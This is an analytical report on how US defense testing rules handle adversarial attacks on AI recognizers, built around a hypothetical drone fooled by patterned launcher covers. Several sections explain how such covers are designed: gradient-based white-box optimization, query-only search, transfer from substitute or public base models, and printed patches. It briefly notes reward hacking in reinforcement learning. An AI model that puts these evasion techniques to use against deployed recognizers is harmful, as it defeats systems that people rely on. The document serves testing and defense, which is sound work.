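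For cyber testing of the Patriot air defense system's command network, the Activity's team studies active threats to keep test parameters realistic and make them "mirror adversary TTP" (tactics, techniques and procedures). That aim points toward tactics that opponents already use, so a test that followed it would include nets over the launchers. But it concerns one kind of testing, and elsewhere in the same account the Activity describes forecasting future threats and briefing testers on projected capabilities. This report later considers whether the emphasis on current tactics in practice leaves out attacks that nobody has seen. The Activity has also continued to develop a board on AI threats and countermeasures, alongside older boards for radio-frequency and infrared threats. Its models of enemy electronic warfare have a longer history.

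### From the plan to the range

Before a test, the Army adds a threat test support package, which describes the threat the test will portray, gives guidance on targets and countermeasures, and explains how the threat fits the wider test program. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to portray a validated threat to a program when one exists, and advises the Army to prepare a package if the test results will support a milestone decision.

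The guidance helps keep nets and decoys in the test, since a tester who leaves them out is departing from it. It does much less to keep covers in, because it applies to them only if someone has validated them as a threat. Otherwise, the package's author can leave them out without breaking any rule.

The way the service buys a system affects which documents the program gets. The guidebook's matrix lists the support package for urgent, middle-tier and major programs, but not for software programs. It lists the targeting risk assessment for major and software programs, but not for urgent or middle-tier ones, which aim to deliver equipment quickly. If the service bought the drone as a middle-tier program, its list would include the support package but not the targeting assessment, and the reverse would be true for an improved recognizer bought separately as software. Because the whole guidebook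 is optional guidance, a program can still ask for a document that isn't on its list, but someone has to think to ask for it.

The test plan turns all this into sorties and launchers. Testers must submit it to the operational test office at least 30 days before the test and describe how the test environment differs from the operational environment that the intelligence agencies define. The Department of Defense manual also calls for the plan to include the threats used in the test and the risks that the mission-based assessment identified. Anyone checking the plan can then compare it with the assessment, and should be able to see if, for example, the assessment recommended covers and the plan has only nets.

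An approved cover may still go unused at the range because the printer delivers late or wind keeps the cloth from lying flat enough for the pattern to work. Testers must report any deviation from the approved plan, including deviations in the threats, so their report to the operational test office should mention a planned cover that was not used. A cover that dropped out at the threat steering group years earlier would not count as a deviation, because it was never in the approved plan.

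### Whether the VOLT requirement survived the reforms

Most of these documents depend in some way on the VOLT report, and the Pentagon has been rewriting the rules around it. According to a change log kept by the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), the department replaced the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System on January 15, 2026. That system was its procedure for approving military requirements and one of the main processes that used threat reports. The log also lists an April 8 change to the instruction on acquisition pathways but doesn't describe what changed.

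The requirement itself appears to have remained in force, at least through that month. The log lists no replacement for the 2020 instruction on acquisition intelligence, which includes VOLT reports among the products that support programs. The Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025), a mandatory rule implementing that instruction, came out in February. The department's 2024 manual on master plans calls the VOLT report "critical to the focus and scope" of testing. Outsiders cannot check everything, because DIA keeps its directive on threat support on a classified network.

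A rule can remain in force but apply to fewer programs. The Department of Defense guidebook requires a system-specific VOLT report for programs on the major acquisition pathway and for those on the operational test office's oversight list. A middle-tier program that is not on the list can have one if the intelligence organizations are able to produce it. Program managers on every pathway must use VOLT reports to plan cybersecurity, but the report could be one shared with similar systems.

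According to GAO, the oversight list lost about a third of its programs between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. Any middle-tier program that left the list would no longer need its own VOLT report, even though the VOLT rule had not changed. If the drone were one of those programs, the steering group, where someone might have mentioned patterned covers, would not have to meet.

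## What the rules for testing AI systems require

A program without a VOLT report still has to follow the manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems that DoD issued in December 2024. The manual applies to every acquisition pathway, to missile defense and to secret programs under special access controls. It also gives testers another basis for including patterned covers in a test because, unlike a VOLT report, it lists kinds of attack that work on AI models, regardless of who carries them out.

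### Attacks a live fire test must include

In only a few lines, the manual requires live fire testing to include poisoning, evasion, interrogation, extraction and "counter-AI techniques". Testers must also consider the larger attack surface, meaning the additional places where an enemy can attack the system, such as its data, model and sensors. This second requirement is much weaker, because testers can meet it by considering whether to dazzle a drone's camera with a laser and deciding against it, whereas a plan with no evasion attack breaks the rule.

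For the reconnaissance drone, each attack needs a different kind of test. To test poisoning, engineers could add pictures of launchers with a white stripe to the training set, label them "no launcher", train a second recognizer on the altered set, and check whether it overlooks striped launchers. For interrogation, they would feed the recognizer chosen pictures and record its outputs. For extraction, they could train a copy on those outputs and measure how often the copy's outputs match the original's. Much of this "live fire" testing would take place on a computer. Only evasion clearly needs a test range, because the cover has to work on a real launcher seen from the air.

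DoD's glossary does little to keep these tests demanding. It has no entry for counter-AI techniques, so the term could be a fifth requirement or just a heading for the other four. It defines interrogation as querying an AI system to obtain "information, insights, or responses", which also describes ordinary use, so a tester could claim to have interrogated the recognizer after showing it ten ordinary photographs.

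The list of attacks applies only to live fire testing. For operational and live fire testing in general, DoD gives robustness against adversarial inputs as one example of what testers can measure, and tests of the model alone "may include" its performance under attack. Once the model is part of the drone, testers must evaluate the consequences of its vulnerabilities, but they could meet that requirement by evaluating only weaknesses the developer has already disclosed. If the program manager successfully argues that the drone needs no live fire testing, evasion testing becomes optional under this manual.

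### Test data that developers never see

The manual divides a program's data into four sets. Developers use a training set to teach the model and a validation set to adjust it. They share a test set with the government's testers so that both measure the finished model the same way. The testers keep the independent test set, which must not share any pictures with the other sets and which the developers must not see.

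This secrecy makes sense. If the drone's developers saw 40 pictures of one patterned cover in the independent set, they could train the recognizer on that pattern and pass the test, but the recognizer would still be just as vulnerable to other patterns.

It is harder to say where the testers' pictures should come from. DoD requires the independent set to use "pre-existing scenarios," such as defense planning scenarios, the Pentagon's standard descriptions of possible wars. This presumably stops testers from inventing a war to suit the system. But engineers can design a cover for this recognizer only after the developers have trained it. A scenario written before then can at most mention covers in general, so the testers would have to supply the pattern themselves.

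Testers have some room to include patterned covers. The independent set must include examples unlike the training data and must allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs". A patterned cover is unlike the training pictures, though it is neither spurious nor erroneous, because someone made it deliberately. DoD also expects the set to grow over time, so testers could add covers later. But one of DoD's suggested measures of an adequate test is how closely the test data match the operational environment. If nobody has photographed a cover in that environment, every picture of one makes the set look less realistic by that measure.

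### What testers may know about the model

Testers can see much of the developers' work, although the developers can't see the testers' pictures. Under the DoD manual, the program manager must ensure that test organizations have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The integrated test team must also get the trained models and the necessary data rights. The test organizations also advise on contract terms covering access to the developer's computing environment, the model's architecture (how its parts connect), its trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and the settings used in training.

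All this would give testers what they need for a white-box attack, which is designed with full inside knowledge of the model. They could run the recognizer on their own computers, add a simulated cover to a few thousand pictures of launchers, and calculate how a small change in each patch of color would affect the recognizer's score. They would then change each patch's color in the direction that lowers the average score across the pictures, so that the pattern works from many angles. They would repeat this until the score stops falling, and would not need to print any cloth before then.

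Some testers may already do part of this calculation for another purpose. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an input affects the output, as a way to understand a model's decisions. For a simple recognizer that adds up weighted pixels, the map is the list of weights. An engineer can start from that map to work out either why the recognizer found a launcher or how to hide one from it.

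In practice, testers may get less than this, even when a contract covers access. DoD wants testers to have enough detail to evaluate the developer's performance results, but a contractor could argue that checking its results does not entitle them to design attacks on its product. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that vendors may call key data proprietary and refuse to share them with independent government testers. According to DoD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the government sometimes cannot even query a model separately from the system that contains it. That guidebook suggests that programs could ask for bids at several levels of data sharing, then compare the price of access with the cost of testing without it.

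Even a complete copy of the model may differ from the one on the drone, because developers may compress a model to fit the drone's processor. The manual tells testers to consider the effects of compression. A cover designed against the full-size model might work less well against the compressed one, so testers also need the compressed version.

### Knowledge, time and the pass mark

Having the model's trained parameters does not determine whether testers should use them to simulate the enemy. The DoD manual does not state how much the simulated enemy knows about the model, how long it may work on an attack, or how well the system must perform under attack to pass.

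Suppose two programs test the same drone. In one, five engineers spend three months working with the trained parameters and design a cover that cuts recall from 94 percent to 12 percent. In the other, one engineer spends a week adapting a pattern from a published paper, and recall falls only to 85 percent. Both programs comply with the manual because both included an evasion attack. The second program manager could report that the drone survived the attack with recall five points above the requirement.

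The first program complied even though its drone did badly, because the manual requires testers to include the attack but does not require the system to withstand it. The master plan must list measures such as accuracy, precision and recall and explain how the program will adapt them to its mission. The program and the officials who approve its plan have to decide whether the drone's 80 percent requirement also applies when the enemy is attacking the recognizer. If it doesn't, the test report could present a recall of 12 percent as a limitation users should know about rather than as a failure.

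DoD has a reasonable case for leaving these questions open. The manual covers everything from missile defense to image-sorting software, so three months of work by five engineers could be too little for one system and a waste of money for another. Live fire testers must also follow companion manuals on survivability and software, which may help them choose an attack. For example, the survivability manual has a rule on the enemy's most dangerous validated courses of action. But DoD could have required each test plan to state its own assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and time, and about what counts as passing, without setting the same assumptions for every test. Without such a requirement, a reader who sees "evasion" in two test reports can't assume that the tests were equally hard.

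### Reinforcement learning and generative AI

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labeled examples, as the drone's recognizer did. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. It also excludes unspecified "other advanced types of AI".

This leaves out some systems that an enemy would want to fool. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the applications of reinforcement learning. If the drone used reinforcement learning to choose its route, the manual would cover its recognizer but not its route planner. An enemy who couldn't fool the recognizer might find a way to make the planner avoid the launchers, and the manual's list of attacks wouldn't require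 anyone to test for that. The planner would still need operational testing as part of the drone, because DoD's general instruction on operational and live fire testing applies whether or not the AI manual does.

The manual does not apply to generative AI, yet it requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as a fault in generated content.

In the December 2024 text, DoD promised to update the manual when test procedures for the excluded kinds of AI mature, but it set no date. Two months later, in its guidebook, DoD described generative AI testing as "still in its infancy" and promised more on generative AI and reinforcement learning in future editions. The guidebook already covers some problems with reinforcement learning, such as models that learn to earn rewards without doing the intended job. Developmental testers can use that advice now, but the guidebook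 cannot lift the manual's exclusions.

### Binding rules and optional advice

Defense Department instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks give practitioners detail on how to meet them, according to a briefing on AI testing by CSIAC (2025), a department information center on cybersecurity. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's work on AI assurance, also publishes test frameworks as guidance. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports that the department more recently added the manual to its binding rules.

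| Document | Kind of testing | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems (December 2024) | Operational and live fire | Binding, with possible exceptions |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems (February 2025) | Developmental | Advisory |
| Guidebook on autonomous systems (September 2025) | Developmental | Advisory |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office frameworks | From model development to use in the field | Advisory |
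| Manual on cyber developmental testing (2026) | Developmental, for cyber threats | Binding |

The operational test office can approve exceptions to the AI manual for programs on its oversight list. The managers of such a program could therefore ask to skip evasion testing, and the office would at least know about the omission.

The manual's binding list of attacks applies to live fire testing, while much of the detailed advice on finding a model's weaknesses is in the optional guidebooks for developmental testing. The drone's developers can most easily retrain the recognizer early on, when a program manager is free to ignore that advice. By the time the list applies, a cover that fools the recognizer may delay the production decision.

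### Advice on finding the worst case

The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems comes closer than the manual to describing the patterned cover. Its glossary defines adversarial instances as inputs made to fool a trained model, and gives as examples "appliqués and camouflage" that confuse image recognizers but not people. The guidebook also says model checks should cover vulnerability to "environmental manipulation" as well as to cyberattack. A tester who wants covers in the developmental test can cite both passages, but the program manager doesn't have to agree.

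The guidebook advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Suppose they show the recognizer 1,000 pictures of launchers, 980 in the open and 20 under patterned covers. If it finds 94 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second, its overall recall is 92 percent, because so few of the launchers are covered. Reporting the two groups separately shows how poorly it recognizes covered launchers.

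Testers usually measure average performance by choosing the test conditions in advance. They might fly the drone at 1,000 and 2,000 meters and assume that its performance at 1,500 meters lies in between. That assumption can fail for a machine-learned model, because a small change in the input can sharply change the output. The guidebook recommends finding the worst case through sequential red-teaming, in which testers use the result of each trial to help choose the next. They might try 50 patterns, keep the five that lower the recognizer's score most, and repeat the process with variations of those five. A competent enemy could work in much the same way, so this method can represent an opponent who optimizes an attack, if testers have time for enough rounds.

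It is impractical to print thousands of covers and fly the drone over each one, so most of the search has to take place in simulation. The automated search tools assume that testers already have an accredited simulated environment. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a simulation accredited for conventional systems needs more testing before anyone uses it for machine learning, because a model may respond to details in the simulated pictures that people ignore. The search could find a pattern that exploits a flaw in the simulated sunlight and does nothing outdoors, so testers would need to print the best few patterns and fly the drone over them.

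Mathematical proof could, in principle, remove the need to guess how clever the enemy is. The guidebook describes formal methods that can sometimes calculate a limit on a model's error that holds for every input within a given range, whoever chooses the input. In one example, a tool verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Someone would also have to choose the range, and a proof that covers slight changes in brightness would not cover a cloth that changes the color of most of the launcher.

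Testers could use the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's frameworks to record assumptions about the enemy. According to the Department of Defense guidebook's summary, the frameworks recommend using a threat model to identify potential threats and the failures they could cause, then developing test cases. They also recommend automated searches for new vulnerabilities and creating adversarial examples during testing and development. The guidebook says threat models could be valuable, but that building and updating them usually takes considerable expertise and money.

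The guidebook also says that opponents learn about American systems. It warns that a public request for proposals can reveal gaps in AI capabilities, and recommends classified requests where necessary. It lists adversaries' responses to American tactics as one reason a fielded model's performance may decline, and recommends continued monitoring. Monitoring is worthwhile, but it would reveal the patterned covers only after an enemy had started using them.

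The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems warns more bluntly that "small but clever adversarial changes" can easily deceive machine-learned components, that there may be no human operator to notice, and that few proven test techniques exist for such problems. If the drone attacked launchers by itself, no analyst would be checking its pictures to notice the oddly patterned cloth.

Besides adversarial testing, the guidebook recommends automatic domain randomization, which generates many variations in conditions such as lighting, weather and sensor noise. This works well for finding accidental failures, including ones testers would not have thought of. It is much less likely to produce a cover that hides a launcher from a recognizer, because random changes, like sensor noise, mostly cancel out. A recognizer could do well in thousands of randomized scenes and still miss a launcher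 under a cover designed to defeat it.

The same guidebook casts doubt on the intelligence that threat-representative tests depend on. It warns that realistic data on how adversaries will behave in future wars are unavailable, and that adversaries conceal their capabilities and tactics and try to mislead American observers. It says that relying on such flawed data could lead to ineffective autonomous systems, among other results. If that is right, an intelligence report that doesn't mention patterned covers is weak evidence that an opponent lacks them, since an opponent who had them would have good reason to hide them.

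## How much the enemy is assumed to know

An opponent that hides its patterned covers will probably also hide what it knows about the drone. Testers who design a cover still have to assume how much the opponent knows, because that largely determines how good the cover will be. Engineers who have the recognizer's weights (its trained parameters) can calculate a pattern that defeats it, while those without them have to experiment on something else or guess. The DoD manual on AI-enabled systems leaves this assumption to each program. Computer security researchers record such assumptions in a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

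### Goal, knowledge and capability

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide to attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, most recently revised by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). In NIST's terms, an attacker may violate a model's availability by stopping it from working when its users need it, its integrity by making it give wrong outputs, or its privacy by extracting secrets such as its weights or training data. An enemy who covers a launcher to fool the recognizer is attacking the recognizer's integrity.

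Capability is what the attacker can control or access. NIST lists six capabilities, including control over training data, control over source code, and the ability to send the model queries and read its answers. An attacker using the cover needs only partial control over the deployed model's inputs. Capability is independent of knowledge, since an army could have a complete copy of the recognizer but no cloth, or have plenty of cloth without knowing what to print on it.

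In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has "full knowledge about the ML system", including the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as how fast the model learns) and any defenses. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system. They may be able to query the model but do not know how its developers trained it. Gray-box attackers fall anywhere between the two. They might know the architecture but not the weights, or have data that closely resemble the training set.

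These definitions leave an important military case unclear. Suppose the enemy recovers the weights from a crashed drone but has never seen the training pictures. NIST gives knowledge of a model and its parameters without the training data as an example of a gray-box attack. But its section on white-box evasion requires only full knowledge of the architecture and parameters, which this enemy has. "White-box" fits better for designing a cover, because the weights alone are enough to design one. If a test plan describes the enemy only as "gray-box", readers can't tell whether the enemy has the weights or has only read marketing material.

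### Attacks without the model

An enemy who doesn't have the model can build or download a substitute, design an attack on the substitute, and then use that attack on the real model. Researchers say the attack transfers if it works on both.

In the earlier example of a recognizer that adds up a million weighted pixels, an enemy who knows every weight can lower the total by 1,000 by moving each pixel one unit. Suppose the enemy has only a substitute model, whose weights have the same sign as the real ones at a fraction *p* of the pixels. Changes based on the substitute lower the total at those pixels and raise it at the others, so the total falls by 1,000 × (2*p* − 1). It falls by 200 if the signs agree at 60 percent of the pixels, and by 20 if they agree at only 51 percent, which is still about 20 times the typical effect of random noise. Real models are not sums of this kind, but Vassilev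 and colleagues cite several studies in which different models learned overlapping boundaries between classes, which has much the same effect.

The other method is to query the real model repeatedly. The enemy could brighten one pixel, see whether the total rises, and so learn the sign of that pixel's weight. Learning every sign this way would take about a million queries. Brightening 100 pixels at a time would take only 10,000, but the weights within each block partly cancel, and if their signs are scattered at random, the resulting attack would lower the total by only about 80. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent practical methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some use the model's confidence scores, and others use only its final answer.

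Querying a reconnaissance drone in flight is difficult because it reports to its own side. The enemy could infer an answer from whether a missile arrives, but this is a slow and expensive way to collect data. A captured drone is much more useful. Even if its engineers have encrypted the weights, the enemy may be able to put pictures in front of the camera and read the reports, as long as the drone still works and has not erased itself. Anti-tamper measures can therefore deny the enemy white-box knowledge without preventing it from querying the drone.

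### What the knowledge is worth

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) ran a carefully controlled experiment on this question, using faces instead of vehicles. They trained 60 detectors of AI-altered faces, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of earlier training and five sets of fakes. They then altered 2,000 fake pictures, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and counted how often a detector that had caught the original fake accepted the altered version as genuine. They used two attacks: AutoAttack, a standard package, and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that allows for small rotations, shifts and noise.

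Both attacks succeeded more than 99 percent of the time when the researchers used the target's own weights. When they designed the attacks on a substitute detector instead, AutoAttack succeeded 7 percent of the time and the Carlini-Wagner version 20 percent, averaged over all the other detectors. By this measure, a secret model looks fairly safe.

After excluding every substitute that had the target's network design or its complete set of training fakes, the researchers found that at least one altered version of a picture still fooled the target 64 percent of the time. This is an upper bound, because a real attacker would need some way to find out which version works. An enemy who can try patterns on a captured drone is closer to that bound, while one who prints a single pattern without testing it is closer to the averages.

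The kind of knowledge that helped the attacker most depended on the attack. Under AutoAttack, sharing the target's network design raised success by 22 percentage points. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, sharing the target's earlier training added 21 points and sharing its training data added 19. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation in training. They also tested invisible changes to digital images of faces, which are very different from physical changes such as putting cloth on a truck.

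Visible patches on vehicles seem to transfer better. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes patches designed to hide vehicles from detectors that combine visible and infrared drone images. A patch optimized on the YOLOv8 detector succeeded 89 percent of the time against YOLOv8 itself, 91 percent against a second detector and 59 percent against a third. On these figures, lacking the target model lowered the attacker's success rate by at most 30 percentage points. But the detectors were probably all trained on the same set of drone images, so the test still assumed an attacker with access to the target's training data.

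*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tries to hide aircraft in overhead images from a detector, using only the detector's outputs. Its program slides a colored square over an aircraft and records how much each position and color lowers the detector's confidence. It then places four plain squares, mostly where confidence fell most, and improves them over 100 rounds by combining and varying the best arrangements. The table compares the percentage of 407 aircraft that each of three detectors missed under this attack and under two attacks that use full knowledge of the detector.

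| Attack | Attacker's access | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 7.1 | 3.0 | 11.3 |
| ColorFD, searching the whole aircraft | Queries | 71.5 | 70.8 | 95.1 |
| ColorFD, searching sensitive areas | Queries | 78.9 | 79.6 | 88.2 |
| AP-PA | Full knowledge | 69.5 | 59.0 | 89.4 |
| BADEI | Full knowledge | 77.2 | 77.6 | 94.8 |

The attacker with queries did about as well as the attackers with full knowledge, so an enemy who can query a detector of this kind apparently does not need the detector's weights to hide most of its aircraft, at least in digital pictures. The weights could still help, because the methods differ in other ways and an attacker with the weights could start from the four squares and improve them by calculation. An older query method in the same experiment hid only 43 to 50 percent of the aircraft, so skill made a large difference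 at the same level of access.

Camouflage that looks more like ordinary military patterns can also transfer to detectors it wasn't designed against. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a German study that Fraunhofer researchers presented at a military communications conference, used one detector, YOLOv10b, to design splinter patterns for clothing in fixed camouflage colors. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false detections, was 0.59 to 0.70 with random patterns in the same colors and 0.26 to 0.29 with the designed ones. Across a range of YOLO models, most of them not used in the design, it fell by 0.37 on average, with drops ranging from 0.18 to 0.51. All the models were trained on the same public image dataset, so a designer who knew only that would already have had a good substitute for the target model.

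### From the screen to the cloth

All these results come from altering digital pictures, where the attacker controls every pixel of the patch. The attacker has less control over a physical patch, because printing changes the colors, cloth wrinkles, and the camera sees the patch from a distance and through haze. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), a study of patterns for whole vehicles, notes that greater range makes a vehicle harder to detect but can also make the camouflage less effective, because the fine texture disappears. In the Fraunhofer study, repainting a pattern in a different palette removed most of its effect.

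In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) assume the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. They compare digital and printed patches for cars seen from above, and measure the drop in the detector's confidence that an object is present.

| Patch | Digital pictures | Printed, street seen from about 40 m | Printed, car park seen from about 60 m |
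|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 66–80% | 25–79% |
| On the ground around the car | 86% | 25–57% | Not reported |

The roof patch lost little of its effect on the street, but the strips on the ground lost a good deal, probably because they have to be placed exactly, while the patch moves with the car. Testers who chose between the two by digital score would have picked the strips, which were the weaker attack outdoors.

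The digital and printed figures are not directly comparable, because the digital column averages the loss of confidence in each picture, while the printed columns compare average confidence with and without the patch. Woo and Lee also credit the physical results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the printed patches may not be the same as the digital ones. Part of the effect comes from covering the roof at all, since a random pattern there removed 29 percent of the detector's confidence in the digital test.

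Guo and colleagues also tried their query attack physically, by putting colored paper on four metal model aircraft under a fixed camera. The detector missed all four. Guo and colleagues warn that changes in viewpoint, scale or camera position can weaken the attack, and a drone in flight would cause all of these changes.

A tester can't calculate the combined loss from transfer and printing by multiplying the two losses, because the result also depends on how strong the pattern was to begin with. A pattern that barely defeats one substitute model may fail once it is printed and tested against a different model, while one that easily defeats ten substitutes may still work. Measuring the combined loss requires printing covers designed at different levels of assumed enemy knowledge and flying over them.

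### Kerckhoffs's principle and the realist reply

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy obtains it. The users keep only the key secret, and they can change the key if they lose it. Security engineers have since extended the idea to other systems and assume that the attacker knows the design.

The argument applies well to weapons. Armies lose equipment in battle, contractors lose files, and the side that has lost a secret may not find out for years. A white-box test is also efficient, because a recognizer that withstands attackers who have its weights should also withstand attackers who know less but have the same time and materials. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case, though they concede that the assumptions are very strong.

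Kerckhoffs's principle fits recognizers less neatly than ciphers because it is unclear what would count as the key. The weights are the obvious candidate, but the transfer experiments show that an attacker without them can do much better than guess. With a good cipher, someone who knows everything except the key can only guess. A recognizer's key would also be harder to change. The service can retrain the recognizer, but a cover that worked on the old version may well work on the new one if the training data and network design are the same. Testers therefore have a reason to check whether old covers still work after retraining, in addition to running the white-box attack.

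Some researchers object that this enemy may not exist. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. They accepted that researchers should consider hypothetical threats but wanted a bias toward real ones. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022), could not identify a single real attacker who had used gradients, which show how each change in the input affects a model's output.

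Their best-known evidence, as Vassilev and colleagues summarize it, comes from a commercial detector of phishing websites. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimization. NIST's other cases support the same conclusion. People who tried to fool a face recognition service to claim unemployment benefits used masks, deepfakes and, in one case, wigs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intruders, where outsiders can neither see the model nor query it.

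This is good evidence about criminals, who can try many simple tricks and need only one to work, but weaker evidence about armies, which have laboratories and plan years ahead. The phishing sample is also biased because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. It therefore excludes attackers skillful enough to make the detector confident that a page was harmless.

Later work also questions how much gradients matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes up the realist objection and describes an attacker who changes a file at random, keeps the best result and repeats. This attacker optimizes without computing a gradient, as the ColorFD program does with its colored squares. For the drone, whether enemy engineers can compute gradients therefore matters less than whether they can get feedback from the drone or a good substitute.

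The necessary skills are available. Guo and colleagues, who work at a university in Beijing with funding from China's national science foundation, published their method openly. In the United States, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at the Army Research Laboratory, describe a similar program in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. It repaints a vehicle in a picture to match its surroundings, then adjusts the paint to fool a known detector. It reduced detection scores by more than 38 percent, and they report that it also works on detectors it was not designed against. These studies do not prove that an army has put such patterns on its vehicles.

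The realistic attack scenario that Gilmer and colleagues ask for is also easy to give here. An enemy could recover a crashed drone, copy its recognizer and print launcher covers designed to fool it. How likely this is depends on the recognizer and how well its developers have protected it, so it is better to decide case by case whether to assume that the enemy knows the system, as Kerckhoffs advised, or only what it could realistically learn.

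### A recognizer built on a public base model

Suppose the drone's developers start with a base model that a company or university has trained on millions of general pictures and put online. They then train it further on pictures of launchers, either by adjusting all its weights or by adding a few final layers and training only those.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much knowing such a base helps an attacker. They trained 352 models from 21 public bases on four sets of pictures and made about 20,000 comparisons, varying what the attacker knew about the developers' further training. They also tried an attack that used only the base, so the attacker didn't need to know what the finished model was for. A base model turns each picture into a list of numbers that summarizes it. The attack changes the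 picture in small steps to make the new list point in as different a direction as possible from the old one, by maximizing 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

This attack did nearly as well as a white-box attack. On average, knowing only the base model helped at least as much as knowing the whole training recipe but none of the weights. The attack also beat a query method, but that comparison means little because the researchers allowed only 10 queries per image and note that such methods usually need 1,000 to 100,000.

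Developers can reduce the risk by retraining all the weights instead of just the final layers, which made attacks designed on substitute models lose much of their effect. The researchers report that the attack using only the base model held up better. They tested with pictures of subjects such as pets and flowers and did not print any of the images, so the numbers for launchers could be quite different.

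The enemy also has to know which base the developers used. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that attacks on a known base worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the final task, but that they transferred to a different base only rarely and unpredictably. The need to know the base protects the drone somewhat, though perhaps not for long. A contractor's conference paper or job advertisement may name the base, and an enemy who is unsure could design one pattern against several popular candidates.

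Kerckhoffs's assumption is true of this recognizer's base model, which anyone can download. The realist argument supports the same conclusion: if attackers prefer whatever is easy, a free copy of most of the recognizer makes optimization easy. A test that leaves out covers designed using the base model would be hard to defend on either view.

### A recognizer trained wholly on secret data

If the developers train a recognizer from scratch on classified pictures and publish nothing about its design, the enemy has no base model to download and must build a substitute from its own pictures.

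The enemy does have one advantage, because the secret pictures show its own launchers. It can photograph them from any angle and in any weather, and probably has more chances to do so than the Americans. But it can't reproduce the accidental features of the secret collection, such as launchers mostly standing on bare concrete. If the recognizer depends on those features, a pattern designed on the enemy's substitute may not exploit that weakness at all.

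In the face experiment, AutoAttack transferred between detectors with different earlier training only 2 to 3 percent of the time, and the other attack 6 to 12 percent. When the detectors shared earlier training, the rates were 12 percent and about 30 percent. The upper bound of 64 percent is probably too high for detectors with different earlier training, because it included substitutes that shared the target's earlier training or some of its data. Patches on vehicles transferred far better, but those detectors had probably been trained on the same pictures.

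The realists therefore have the better case as long as the drone's model stays secret. An enemy with no copy of the model, no stolen data and no drone to experiment on would probably gain more from nets and decoys than from covers designed to fool the model. Testing the drone only against covers designed using the model's weights would be too harsh.

A crash or theft can change what the enemy knows. A stolen set of training pictures would let the enemy build a much closer substitute, and a captured drone would let it check each pattern. Kerckhoffs's principle would then describe the enemy reasonably well, even though it did not on the day of the test. Because the secret may last for the drone's whole life or only a few hours, a single figure in a test report can't cover both cases.

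### Knowledge levels in a test plan

A test plan could define levels of enemy knowledge and report the drone's performance at each. For each comparison, Arakelyan and colleagues list what the attacker knows about the training data, the weights, the base model and the method of further training, and mark everything else as unknown. A plan for the drone could do the same with four levels: public facts, the base model, the training data and the weights. It should treat queries separately, because an enemy may gain the ability to query the model at any level of knowledge.

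The drone and the recall figures below are invented. At every level, the same number of engineers have three months to design a cover, and testers fly the drone over 50 covered launchers.

| What the enemy has | Recall if it cannot try covers on a drone | Recall if it can try them on a captured drone |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 84% | 56% |
| Public facts and the base model | 60% | 32% |
| All of the above and the training data | 46% | 24% |
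| All of the above and the weights | 12% | 12% |

The drone meets its 80 percent requirement in only one of the eight cells. In the bottom row, a captured drone gives the enemy almost no further advantage, since an enemy who has the weights can run as many queries as it likes on its own computers. A recognizer trained from scratch would have no base-model row. The order of the levels is partly a convention, because an enemy could steal the training pictures without learning which base model the developers used. In that case, the plan should list that combination as a separate row.

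The engineers should work from the top row down, because they can't forget the weights once they have seen them. They will improve with practice, which will slightly inflate the measured value of the information they get later. Using a separate team for each row would avoid this, but it would cost more, and differences in skill between teams could affect the results.

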